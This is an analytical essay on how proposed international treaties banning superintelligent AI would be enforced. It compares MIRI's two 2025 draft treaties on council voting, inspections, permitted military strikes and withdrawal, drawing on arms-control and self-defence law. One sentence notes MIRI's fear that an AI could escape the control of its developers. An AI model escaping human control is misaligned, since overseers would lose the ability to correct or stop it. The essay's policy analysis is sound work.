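Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have avoided the veto by leaving out collective punishment of violators. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. New START, which lasted from 2011 to 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each treaty set up a joint commission to discuss complaints, and each allowed a party to withdraw if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. A party had to give six months' notice under INF and three months' under New START.

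Each government judges the evidence and chooses its own response, so no third state can veto the finding or the penalty. The accused state can still stop inspections on its own territory. No one can order other countries to join an embargo, since they are not parties to the treaty.

The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations. After years of talks, the United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. Withdrawal freed the United States to build the same kind of missile but did not make Russia remove any. New START ended in a similar way. Russia refused to resume inspections after the pandemic and suspended its participation in February 2023, although it promised to keep to the warhead limit. The United States responded by withholding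 data about its own forces, but inspections did not resume.

Reciprocity has nevertheless succeeded against a permanent member at least once. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did not allow one. The United States said it would not sign a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle it and admitted the violation. The threat worked because Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted the new treaty more than an unfinished radar, and the radar was too large to hide.

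Matching a rival's violation works better with missiles than with some other dangers, because two rivals with similar arsenals may deter each other. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a government that answered a rival's forbidden project with its own would only add to the danger. Withdrawal from an AI treaty would then be useful mainly as a threat made before the violator finished its project.

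## Who can rule that a state has broken the treaty: two MIRI drafts

MIRI's technical governance team wrote two drafts of an AI ban in 2025, and they give very different bodies the power to rule that a state has broken the treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published in September with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, creates a council that votes by majority, much like the IAEA Board. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), published two months later, requires the United States and China to agree, which makes it closer to the INF Treaty.

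### A majority of fifteen

The September draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with an Executive Council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the Security Council would each have a seat, and the other ten members would be elected by region for two years. The Security Council has the same split between permanent and elected members, but under the draft's Article III each Executive Council member has one vote and none has a veto. A simple majority approves inspections and nearly everything else. Appointing or recalling the Director-General, who runs the agency's technical staff, requires a two-thirds majority. *If Anyone Builds It* justifies the five reserved seats by pointing to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would probably have failed early without the same five states as central partners.

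How many votes make a majority is less clear. Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council" for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and this most naturally means eight of the fifteen members. Article III requires only "a majority" for a finding that a state broke the treaty. The quorum is ten, so six votes might be enough if only ten members attended. Another clause, apparently written for changes to the technical rules, requires the Council to seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of those present and voting. If that clause also covers findings, abstentions would lower the number further. A great power that lost by six votes to four would contest the result, so a real treaty would have to state the number.

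The quorum also lets a minority stop the Council. To defeat an inspection by vote, an accused state needs eight members to vote no or abstain. But if it persuades five others to stay away with it, only nine members remain and the Council cannot decide anything. Article III sets no penalty for staying away. The five permanent members could block a decision this way with one elected member, though the United States and China would rarely want to boycott the same case.

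Neither draft stops an accused state from voting on its own case, but this matters little in a council of fifteen, where that state has only one vote. The majority rule would also be hard to undo, because changing the voting procedure requires an amendment, which any party can reject. A great power that joined without a veto could not easily get one later.

### Consensus of two

The Executive Council in the November draft initially has two members, the United States and China. "All proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus", and each member can veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, which takes over the agency's technical work. Article X also requires consensus for a challenge inspection, so each country can refuse an inspection on its own territory. Molotov had given up that power, at least for the inspectors' daily work, in December 1946.

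The draft reduces the number of states with a veto from five to two. Russia, Britain and France would not be on this Council, so they could not protect themselves or their allies there. The two members may invite selected parties to join a debate and see sensitive information, but not to vote. If the Council later admits new members and keeps its consensus rule, each new member will gain a veto.

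The United States or China could also weaken the Technical Body without vetoing any particular case. The Council appoints the Director-General and adopts the budget, which its members fund. If the appointment and the budget count as proactive decisions, either country could leave the post empty or block the money, much as Russia and China kept the Iran sanctions panel without staff. Under the September draft, all parties contribute to the budget and vote on it.

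Article IV of the November draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve in writing, at the site, any declared training run above 10²² FLOP. Either side may refuse, so one power can stop the training, whereas the veto under Article X lets it stop an investigation. Under the September draft, the agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval of a declared run unless it asks for more time. The November draft is therefore stricter than the September draft on declared training, though it is more lenient with a great power that hides its training.

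Both drafts take their challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its voting rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part. Under MIRI's drafts, an inspection goes ahead only if the Council approves it. If the November draft had kept the Convention's rule, nobody could have stopped an inspection in a dispute between the United States and China. Each could have inspected the other on demand, up to the limit of 20 inspections a year that both drafts set for each country. A state that can refuse every inspection hardly needs this limit, which is there to prevent harassment.

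No government requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well its rule would work against a great power. Still, governments, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have accepted a reverse vote on inspections of their own territory.

### From complaint to ruling

Article XI, on disputes, is almost identical in the two drafts. Any party may notify another of a suspected violation and inform the Director-General and the Council. The accused must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a reply, and MIRI chose a shorter period because AI work moves quickly. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser may ask the Council for help, including an inspection. The Council may order a technical report or hold closed sessions before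 it rules.

Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough that parties will wait for a ruling before using force. But the deadlines apply to the accused state's replies, and the Council has no deadline for its ruling. An accused state that misses a deadline faces no separate penalty, although its silence would presumably allow the accuser to go to the Council.

If the Council finds a violation, Article XI lists four things it may do:

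1. require more monitoring of the state's AI activities, or restrictions on them;
2. require the state to give up AI hardware;
3. call for sanctions;
4. recommend that parties take Protective Actions, which can include military force.

Only the first two are binding, and they bind only the violator, which has already ignored its duties. Every other government could go on trading with it after a ruling. If the violator refused to hand over its chips, the Council could only encourage others to act. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that the Council's recommendations could go to the General Assembly and the Security Council. In the Security Council, the United States or China could veto binding sanctions against itself.

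The September draft removes the veto from three of the four enforcement decisions (to inspect, to find a violation and to order a response), but unlike Baruch's plan, it lets the Council find a violation and then do nothing. This makes the treaty easier for other governments to accept, because they would not be promising to join an embargo against China or the United States whenever eight members voted for one. However, even a unanimous ruling might do the violator little harm.

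### A suspected training run in China

Suppose the United States suspects that an undeclared data centre in China is training a model with 3×10²⁴ FLOP. That is three times the limit in both drafts, and about what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Ten thousand H100 chips, worth about $300 million at MIRI's prices, would finish the run in about nine days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Satellites could show the building and its power supply, but not whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one, which both drafts allow. The case would therefore depend on an inspection or an informant.

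The table shows what happens if the United States complains first, gets an unsatisfactory answer on the fifth day and immediately asks for an inspection.

| Step | Latest day | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| China acknowledges the complaint | 1½ | Required | Required |
| China explains itself | 5 | Required | Required |
| The Council decides on an inspection | 6, if it first spends 24 hours seeking consensus | Eight of fifteen votes | China can refuse, and the inspection fails |
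| China opens the site | 7 | Required | Required only if China agreed to the inspection |
| The Council rules | No deadline | Six to eight votes, or fewer with abstentions | Probably needs China's vote |

If Russia votes with China, and Britain and France vote with the United States, the American side has three votes under the September draft and needs five more from the ten elected members. If it gets them, inspectors could enter on the seventh day, two days before the end of a training run that began on the day of the complaint. If the run began a week earlier, they would find a trained model. The United States could instead go straight to Article X, which lets a party request an inspection on credible information without first waiting five days for an explanation. Inspectors might then enter on the second day.

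China could still delay an inspection by refusing to approve the inspectors, because both drafts require approval from the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection. Lists of inspectors approved in advance should prevent most disputes, but neither draft forbids a government from withdrawing its approval after it is accused. A state that rejected every team would in effect veto the inspection, even under the draft meant to have no veto.

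China could also refuse access to the site. This would violate Article X, and a majority could rule against China without anyone having seen the chips. But the ruling would establish only that China had refused access. That is weaker than a finding of illegal training, because Article II of both drafts presumes that any unauthorized training run above the limits aims at superintelligence, and this presumption doesn't cover refusing access.

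If the inspectors did confirm the run, the presumption would make the Council's task easier. The Council would only have to decide whether the run exceeded the limit and whether anybody had authorized it, not whether the violation was "wilful", as the 1946 clause required. But a company that exceeded the limit through a miscalculation would fall under the same presumption as a secret military project.

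Under the November draft, the case proceeds in the same way until the fifth day. The United States then asks for an inspection, the step most likely to produce proof, and China blocks it by refusing. American officials cannot enter the site, but they can keep watching from outside, and both drafts forbid China to interfere with satellites or deliberately conceal the site.

### Whether a finding is a "proactive" decision

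The United States might still ask the Council for a ruling based on US intelligence. Whether China could block that ruling depends on the meaning of "proactive", which the November draft does not define.

One can reasonably argue that a finding is not proactive, because the Council makes it in response to a complaint. The next sentence of Article III also provides that without consensus "the proposed changes are not adopted", which fits a new budget or policy better than a judgment about something a state has already done. One can also argue the opposite, because a finding is a Council decision with serious consequences and Article III contains no other voting rule for the Council to use.

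With only two members on the Council, the dispute makes almost no difference. China can block a finding whether it needs consensus or a majority, because a majority of two members is both of them. China could also block a finding by the Technical Body, because each member can veto that body's decisions. The United States could get a ruling against China only if one member could act for the whole Council, and nothing in the draft supports that.

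Barring the accused state from voting, the usual remedy when a state judges its own case, would leave the accuser as the only judge. The Council would need at least a third member to rule fairly on a dispute between the first two. The meaning of "proactive" would also become important in a larger Council. If findings did not require consensus, a majority of a five-member Council could outvote China, so the two founders would have good reason to settle the wording before admitting anyone else.

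### The same case against the United States

If China suspected the same training run in the United States, it would start with two votes under the September draft, its own and Russia's. If Britain and France sided with the United States, China would need six of the ten elected members, one more than the United States needed against China. That one-vote advantage is much smaller than the advantage the Soviet Union feared in the 1940s. Neither power could be sure of winning a vote against the other or of defeating one against itself.

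The November draft applies the same rules to both powers, so the United States can refuse the inspection just as China could. But a private company could be doing the training without the government's knowledge. Article IV requires a government that discovers an illegal run to report and halt it, so an American administration that meant to comply might welcome Chinese inspectors as a way to clear itself. The consensus rule can therefore work when a company or a rogue agency breaks the treaty, but it fails in the case a rival fears most, when the government itself ordered the run.

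The two drafts also differ when the accused state is an ally of the United States or China. Under the November draft, the United States could block the inspection if the illegal run were in Britain, and China could do the same for Pakistan. Under the September draft, the United States or China would have to persuade seven other members to withhold their support, or five to stay away.

### Why MIRI moved from fifteen members to two

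Scher and colleagues give several reasons for the two-power Council. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement can work without them, and the Council reflects where power already lies. An agreement is easier to change when fewer states have to consent. If each power uses its own intelligence services to check the other, both get the assurance they need while giving up as little autonomy as possible. Scher and colleagues also expect that a coalition led by these two could attract nearly all other states, or suppress AI development in those that stayed out.

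These are good reasons to give the two powers the leading role, but weaker reasons to require both to agree before either can be inspected. Two governments may well change a FLOP limit faster than fifteen could, but they cannot decide anything about a suspected violation if one of them is the suspect and refuses to agree. The notes on Article XI do not discuss a case against either power.

The September draft had already discussed a two-power treaty as an alternative. If Anyone Builds It warns that a central agency requires more trust between governments, which might doubt that the agency is independent of its most powerful members. The fifteen-member version illustrates what could work if leaders around the world recognized the danger. The November change therefore seems to reflect a lower estimate of how much authority the great powers would hand over, more than a finding that majority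 voting was unsound. If that estimate is right, the September draft would enforce the ban better on paper but might never get the signatures it needs.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) defends cooperation between the two rivals by comparing it to wartime alliances, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia, or Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany. The comparison explains why enemies might join forces against a common threat, but it is less helpful when one of the allies may be creating the threat. In the essay's example of a plausible future, one power is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to hesitate. The hesitant power is more likely to cheat, and the November draft lets it refuse the inspection.

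MIRI has not changed this design since. Its informal summary of May 2026 describes a Council that acts by "unanimous consensus" and consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China, which makes expansion sound a little less likely than the original did. MIRI says the Council could also serve as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. It might be neutral in a dispute between other states, such as Brazil and India, but its two members would have to judge any dispute between themselves. The paper came out again in conference proceedings in July 2026, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). That version keeps the same Council and the same reasons for it, and refers readers to the 2025 paper for the articles. The posts listed on the MIRI team's blog, the newest from 9 September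 2026, include no revised draft.

### Two national judgments in place of one ruling

The November draft partly makes up for the missing ruling by helping each power judge for itself whether the other is cheating, as each side could under the INF Treaty. Under Article X, the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, and the Technical Body must give both of them everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. American analysts would therefore still get the Technical Body's chip records and informants' reports even if China used its veto to keep inspectors out of a data centre.

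The September draft would require the agency to give every party enough information to check any determination that a declared run broke the treaty. The November draft gives only the United States and China a right to all the information. If Washington accused Beijing and the Council could not agree, other governments, such as India or France, would have to rely on their own intelligence or on the word of one of the two rivals. Governments asked to join an embargo would have no official finding to point to, and Beijing could keep insisting that the accusation was unproven.

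## Force without a council vote: the Protective Actions article

Article XII of both MIRI drafts allows any party to attack a project that it believes, based on its own intelligence reports, is working towards superintelligence, without first asking the Executive Council or the Security Council. This self-help enforcement is the closest the drafts come to the punishment Baruch proposed, which no great power could stop. But Baruch wanted punishment to be certain, and Article XII only permits it.

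### When a party may act

The nine paragraphs of Article XII are almost identical in the two drafts. Paragraph 1 justifies protective actions on the grounds that building ASI anywhere would threaten everyone, that states have a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and that the danger could grow so fast that states may have to strike first to defend themselves.

Paragraph 2 allows a party to act on "credible evidence" that any state or other actor, whether or not it has joined the treaty, is working towards ASI in breach of the treaty's main limits, or "imminently intends" to. Neither draft defines credible evidence or assigns anyone to check it beforehand. The breaches include illegal training, hidden chips and banned research, but not the refusal of a challenge inspection. Refusing an inspection therefore does not by itself expose a government to attack, though its rivals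 would probably treat the refusal as evidence.

Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", a party must first try other approaches, such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. These are only examples, so a government that had refused a few visas could claim to have complied. Most of the cases that matter would be time-sensitive, because an illegal training run could finish in days, whereas sanctions usually take months to have an effect. The party using force also decides whether a situation is time-sensitive.

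Paragraph 3 permits measures ranging from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military attacks on particular facilities. Under paragraph 4, parties are to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of war is stricter. It forbids attacks on civilian property that contributes nothing to military action, and a commercial data centre might well qualify.

### When the attack must stop, and what happens afterwards

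Paragraph 5 bans using ASI as a pretext for seizing territory or resources or changing a regime. Under paragraph 6, the attacker must publish a statement of the attack's purpose, its targets, and the conditions for ending it. The attacker does not have to publish its evidence, and it may delay the statement for security reasons, although Article 51 allows no such delay in reporting to the Security Council. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the burden of justifying self-defence falls on the state that uses force.

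Under paragraph 7, the attack must end once the treaty's organization certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, someone verifies that the violator has surrendered or lost its chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

In paragraph 8, the most unusual part of the article, the parties promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations, aggression or grounds for using force, and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. The promise binds the target's allies as well as the target. If China, Japan and the United States all belonged to the treaty and China struck a data centre in Japan, the United States would have to accept that its defence treaty with Japan did not apply.

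However, the promise in paragraph 8 covers only actions that meet the article's requirements. A government under attack will rarely agree that they do, and will say that the evidence was false or that the attacker skipped the peaceful alternatives. The paragraph therefore restrains governments that admit their guilt, and these are the least likely to need restraining.

Paragraph 9 requires the Executive Council to review every Protective Action afterwards. If the Council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it may use its powers under Article XI against the attacker, which include calling for sanctions but not ordering compensation.

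### How the veto disappears and then comes back

Article XII avoids the veto by letting one government make all four enforcement decisions. That government inspects with its own satellites and informants, finds the violation, chooses the response and carries it out, without a vote that others could block. A permanent member could still veto a Security Council resolution against the violator, but the veto would only help the attacking government show that it had tried the Council first.

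The November draft restores the veto after an attack, when it can protect the attacker. Suppose the United States destroys a Chinese data centre and China asks the Executive Council to find that the strike was unnecessary. The United States, as one of the Council's two members, can block the finding. Either member can also protect an ally that carries out a strike in the same way. The November draft therefore keeps the protection for violators that Baruch objected to, and extends it to a state that attacks another without good reason.

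The attacker could probably also block the certificate that would require it to stop. If the United States were attacking China and the Coalition Technical Body decided to certify that China had ended its forbidden work, the United States could veto that decision, as it can any other. China would then have to surrender its chips or wait for the United States to declare the threat over.

The September draft handles this much better. The attacker has one of fifteen votes in the review, the agency's certificate ends the action, and the Council reports its findings to the Conference, where every party has a vote. The penalties would still be weak, but a government that bombed the wrong building would face an official finding it could not prevent.

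### Leaving the treaty

Article XV allows a party to withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give twelve months' notice, and during that year it must send its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment out of the country or permanently disable them. A state that has left "remains subject to Protective Actions" if credible evidence indicates that it is working towards ASI.

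This closes a gap that North Korea used when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. It also makes leaving very hard. The United States would have to give up most of its AI industry to leave in good standing, and could then be attacked if it started again. Scher and colleagues accept that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. They describe the terms as a way to reduce the need for force, since neighbours would have little reason to bomb a country without chips.

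The precedent cited for the rule that a former party stays liable is Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council adopted that resolution under Chapter VII, with every permanent member in favour. The resolution shows that a state cannot escape the Council by leaving a treaty, but it provides no precedent for letting individual members attack.

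MIRI also lists ways to enforce the treaty against a departing state without an attack, which the drafts leave as options. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would shut them down permanently, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. These measures would avoid the veto as well as bombing would, and would raise far fewer legal problems, because the state would have agreed to them in advance and nobody would have to cross its border.

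### Whether Article 51 covers a training run

MIRI describes Article XII in two ways in its summary of May 2026. In one place the agreement "acknowledges the right" of states to carry out narrow operations, and in another it "authorizes" them. The difference matters legally. If states already have the right, Article XII mainly adds procedure, and if they don't, the treaty has to create it. Paragraph 1 takes the first route, and its argument runs as follows:

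1. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence.
2. The development of ASI anywhere threatens every party.
3. The threat is so large and so fast that a state which waits for it may be unable to respond.
4. A party may therefore use force before anyone has attacked it.

Many governments would dispute the second and third steps, which are claims about AI. Even if those claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because Article 51 requires an armed attack and the Charter leaves mere threats to the Security Council.

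A state that relies on Article 51 must identify the attack and show how its target was connected to that attack. The International Court of Justice applied this test in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, when it rejected the US justification for attacking Iranian oil installations in the 1980s. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Opinio Juris, 2026) uses the same test to condemn Iran's strikes on Gulf states that had not attacked it. A state that used force to stop an AI model partway through training would have no attack to identify.

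MIRI's own account of the danger makes it harder to justify this use of force as self-defence. Self-defence is a right against an attacker, but MIRI mainly fears that an AI will escape the control of people who never meant to hurt anyone. A government that started such a project would be reckless, but it would not be attacking its neighbours.

The law has a separate excuse for accidents of this kind, called necessity. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker wrecked outside British waters, to burn off its oil, and nobody seriously objected. That resembles MIRI's case in some ways, but the ship was already a wreck and its crew had gone. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts such rules, also holds that necessity cannot excuse breaching a peremptory norm, a rule that states may not depart from even by agreement, such as the ban on aggression.

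Just Security reports that some lawyers argue ordinary rules cannot stop a state from protecting itself against an existential threat. They can cite a 1996 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice declined to say whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival was at stake. But the Court was discussing extreme cases of self-defence, so a state would still have to show that it faced an actual or imminent attack.

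### Imminence

Many lawyers accept that a state may defend itself before an attack begins. The usual test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The Statesman's *Self-defence* calls this the prevailing standard for acting before an attack, but ANU Reporter's *Why the US strikes on Iran are illegal* notes that neither the Security Council nor the International Court of Justice has clearly endorsed any right to strike first.

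Marko Milanovic, a law professor cited by Middle East Eye, distinguishes three positions on self-defence. The strict reading of Article 51 allows a state to defend itself only after an attack. A broader reading also allows it to act when an attack is imminent. The broadest would allow it to strike at distant or hypothetical dangers, and almost every government rejects that.

Article XII needs a generous version of the middle position. Some lawyers count an attack as imminent if the attacker intends and is able to carry it out and the victim has reached its last chance to prevent it. MIRI has a serious argument about the last chance, because on its view nobody could undo the creation of ASI. Intention is harder for it to establish, for the reason already given. Article XII also applies "imminently" to the start of forbidden work, whereas the *Caroline* test applies to an imminent attack. A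 country that is days from starting a training run could still be years from endangering anybody.

### Osirak and the strikes on Iran

States have argued about this twice in cases close to MIRI's. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make bombs, and that an attack after it started up would have spread radiation. The Security Council rejected this last-chance argument. In Resolution 487, passed unanimously twelve days after the raid, it condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress.

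The resolution imposed no sanctions, and the United States would have blocked any. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said Israel had broken the Charter because it had not exhausted peaceful means. Her reasoning would leave some room for an attack by a state that had exhausted them, and it makes paragraph 2 of Article XII look easier to defend than most other arguments do. The raid's practical value is also doubtful, since Iraq then pursued a secret enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 war.

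On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June. Israel claimed self-defence, and the United States claimed to be acting in Israel's defence. Russia and China condemned the strikes as violations of the UN Charter. The G7 governments affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, but the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that the American strikes had no legal basis even if their aim was legitimate. The Security Council passed no resolution on the legality of the strikes, and the United States could have vetoed one.

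Many lawyers said more bluntly that the strikes were illegal. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) calls them manifest violations of the Charter because Iran had launched no attack and none was imminent. A group of UN human rights experts said the strikes also broke peremptory norms, according to the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, and scholars who signed a petition on Völkerrechtsblog found no legal basis for preventive self-defence. When the two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, Israel's defence ministry called it a "preemptive strike" (Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026)). Just Security describes a broad consensus forming among international lawyers that these strikes also went beyond Article 51.

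The American defence of the 2026 campaign would be of little use to a party relying on Article XII. Reed Rubinstein of the State Department argues that the new strikes were part of an armed conflict under way since June 2025 at the latest (reproduced in Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026). If so, the United States did not need a rule that allows attacks on weapons programmes, because it was already fighting Iran. The United States and China are not fighting each other, so neither could use this argument to justify attacking the other's data centre.

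MIRI cites the June 2025 strikes as a precedent, along with the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that powerful states attack weapons programmes without a new Security Council vote. They are much weaker evidence that the law permits such attacks, since no government has officially admitted to Stuxnet, and Russia and China called the 1998 bombing illegal.

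### Whether parties can consent in advance

The treaty may do better as a source of new rights. A government can lawfully invite foreign forces to fight on its own territory, as Iraq did against Islamic State in 2014. By ratifying Article XII, a state would arguably be giving such consent in advance. But the consent would still have to be valid on the day of the attack, when the government would almost certainly be objecting.

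The Treaty of Guarantee of 1960 is the best-known test. Cyprus accepted that if its constitutional settlement was upset and the three guarantors, Britain, Greece and Turkey, could not act together, each could act alone with the "sole aim" of restoring it. Cyprus soon argued that this could not include force, or that the UN Charter overrode it if it did. In July 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, Turkey invoked the clause and invaded. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, but Turkish troops still hold about a third of the island. This suggests that paragraph 5 of Article XII, which relies on a similar restriction on the attacker's aims, may not prevent a similar occupation.

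Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, is a more respectable precedent. It gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. But the Assembly of heads of state must decide to intervene, by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, and it has never done so. In January 2016 it declined to send troops to Burundi without the government's agreement. Article 4(h) supports the idea that states can agree beforehand to intervention by their own organization, but not the idea that they can leave the decision to a single rival.

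A treaty that permitted aggression would be void under peremptory norms, and Article 103 of the Charter puts Charter obligations above those in other treaties. Whether either rule applies depends on whether a state's consent to the use of force remains valid after its government objects. Force that a state has validly accepted is arguably neither aggression nor a breach of the Charter, so neither rule would apply. Both would apply in full if the consent lapsed when the government objected. Lawyers disagree about this, and a careful government would not assume that a court would side with the attacker. MIRI's team admits in If Anyone Builds It that it is "not well-versed in international law" and expects experts to rework the text.

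The consent argument fails for states that never joined. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that has not accepted it, so if Russia stayed outside, it would keep the full protection of the Charter. A state that has withdrawn is a harder case. Some treaties bind former members for a time. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing foreign investments for twenty years after a country leaves. But compensating an oil company is a much smaller burden than accepting air strikes, and Article XV calls a state that has withdrawn a non-party.

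### If the evidence is wrong

Suppose analysts are watching 201 large data centres, one of which is training an illegal model. Their method always catches the illegal site and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the lawful ones. They will flag five sites, four of them lawful. Each report might look credible by itself, but an attack on any one of the five would probably hit the wrong target. Chip records and informants would improve the odds, but 2 per cent is already an optimistic error rate for judging from outside what a data centre is doing.

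Governments have made this sort of mistake, or something close to it. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because a soil sample seemed to show it was making an ingredient for nerve gas. American officials later had doubts about the evidence. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the Council never did. In June 2025 Israel told the Council that Iran had been developing trigger mechanisms and warhead plans, according to Völkerrechtsblog. Four days later the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. The IAEA had inspectors in Iran and could not confirm Israel's case, though this doesn't show that Israel was wrong.

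Article XII would be considerably safer if the attacker first had to request an inspection, and could strike only after the suspect had refused or the inspectors had found evidence of a violation. An innocent government could then protect its data centre by admitting the inspectors. Under the September draft, this requirement would delay an attack by as little as two days. Under the November draft, the accused might be a Council member that could veto the inspection, so the treaty would have to count its veto as a refusal.

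### If the violator has nuclear weapons

A strike on the United States or China could start a nuclear war. Let *p* be the chance that the forbidden project would lead to human extinction, *s* the chance that a strike would prevent this, *q* the chance that the strike would start a nuclear war, and *k* how many times worse extinction would be than that war. The strike reduces the expected harm only if *p* × *s* × *k* is greater than *q*.

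The treaty's low limits make that condition hard to meet. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expected models below it to be safe with current methods, and the slightly larger models that already exist have not killed anyone. For a run just over the limit, *p* might be one in a thousand. If a strike had an even chance of success and extinction were ten times worse than nuclear war, the left side would be 0.005, and a 1 per cent risk of war would be too high. Counting all future generations would make *k* much larger and could reverse the answer. The chance of extinction would be higher if the run belonged to a large secret programme, or if better algorithms had made the same computation more dangerous.

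These figures are illustrative, but a nuclear power deciding whether to cheat would make a similar calculation. It could reasonably expect its rival to tolerate a small violation, and then a slightly larger one. By the time the danger clearly justified a strike, the project might be nearly finished. Cyber sabotage seems a more likely response because it carries less risk of war, though it may only delay the work. Against a country with no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally, *q* is close to zero and the threat is much easier to believe.

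### The case for putting it in writing

MIRI accepts that a treaty could leave the threat of force unstated, as most arms agreements do, but gives two reasons to be explicit. The threat is central to the agreement, and violators will take it more seriously if they know the terms. Written terms can also limit abuse by requiring public reasons and forbidding conquest. Israel attacked Osirak without a treaty clause permitting it, and states afraid of superintelligence would presumably do the same, which is some reason to agree on the limits first. A rival idea would leave the threat of sabotage outside any treaty, so no state would have promised to observe such limits.

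The second reason would be stronger if someone independent could enforce the limits. In the November draft nobody can enforce them against the United States or China, while the permission to attack takes effect at once. A government that wanted to cripple a competitor's chip industry would gain a new legal argument and would risk little in the review.

One forum user raised a broader objection in a comment on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article in which MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for international enforcement of this kind. The user wrote that such a treaty would be an "unprecedented sanctioning of force", that no government had signed anything like it to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that those weapons had spread less than many experts had feared. The user is right about the history. India and Pakistan stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and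 built bombs without anyone attacking their programmes. MIRI would answer that the world could survive a few more nuclear states but not one superintelligence. That is a good answer if MIRI is right about the danger, but it will persuade few people who disagree with MIRI about that.

MIRI goes further in its essay on the agreement as a wartime coalition than in the notes to Article XII. It argues that coalitions exist to defeat threats, whereas alliances such as NATO exist to deter them. In its view, some governments and companies want superintelligence too much to be deterred, so the coalition would have to make them unable to build it. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for explicit terms, because a clear warning is useful mainly against those it can deter. MIRI could reply that most states can be deterred and that force is for the rest. It admits that readers may doubt whether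 the threat is clear, external or possible to defeat, but it doesn't consider what happens if one member of the coalition has to attack another.

A reader who replied to MIRI's essay online thought it very risky for the United States and China to fight each other over AI, and much less risky for them to keep the technology from countries further behind, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons. The two powers would probably use Article XII this way. They would then direct most of the force at countries outside the treaty, against which the legal case is weakest because they never consented to it.

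## Sanctions in other AI ban and compute treaty proposals

Most other AI treaty proposals are more precise about how much training to forbid than about the consequences for a government that exceeds the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and discusses five processes that an agreement would need: scientific consensus, standards, auditing, verification and incentives. It has no separate heading for punishment, but it includes trade restrictions among the incentives.

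### Referral to the Security Council

In November 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a complete text, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. It would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit MIRI later chose, and regulate those above 10²¹. Article V would require each government to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, declare where its large concentrations of advanced chips are, and negotiate rules for outside investigators. Article II would also require governments to investigate credible threats and report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council.

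The duty to report covers any "individual or group" suspected of such work, which fits a company better than a government. The Charter lets any member complain to the Council, so China could complain about an American project, but the United States could veto sanctions. The treaty's own article on disputes offers only negotiation or another peaceful method that both sides choose, so the United States could refuse any procedure in which a neutral body might rule against it. It could also keep investigators out until governments had agreed on the rules for them.

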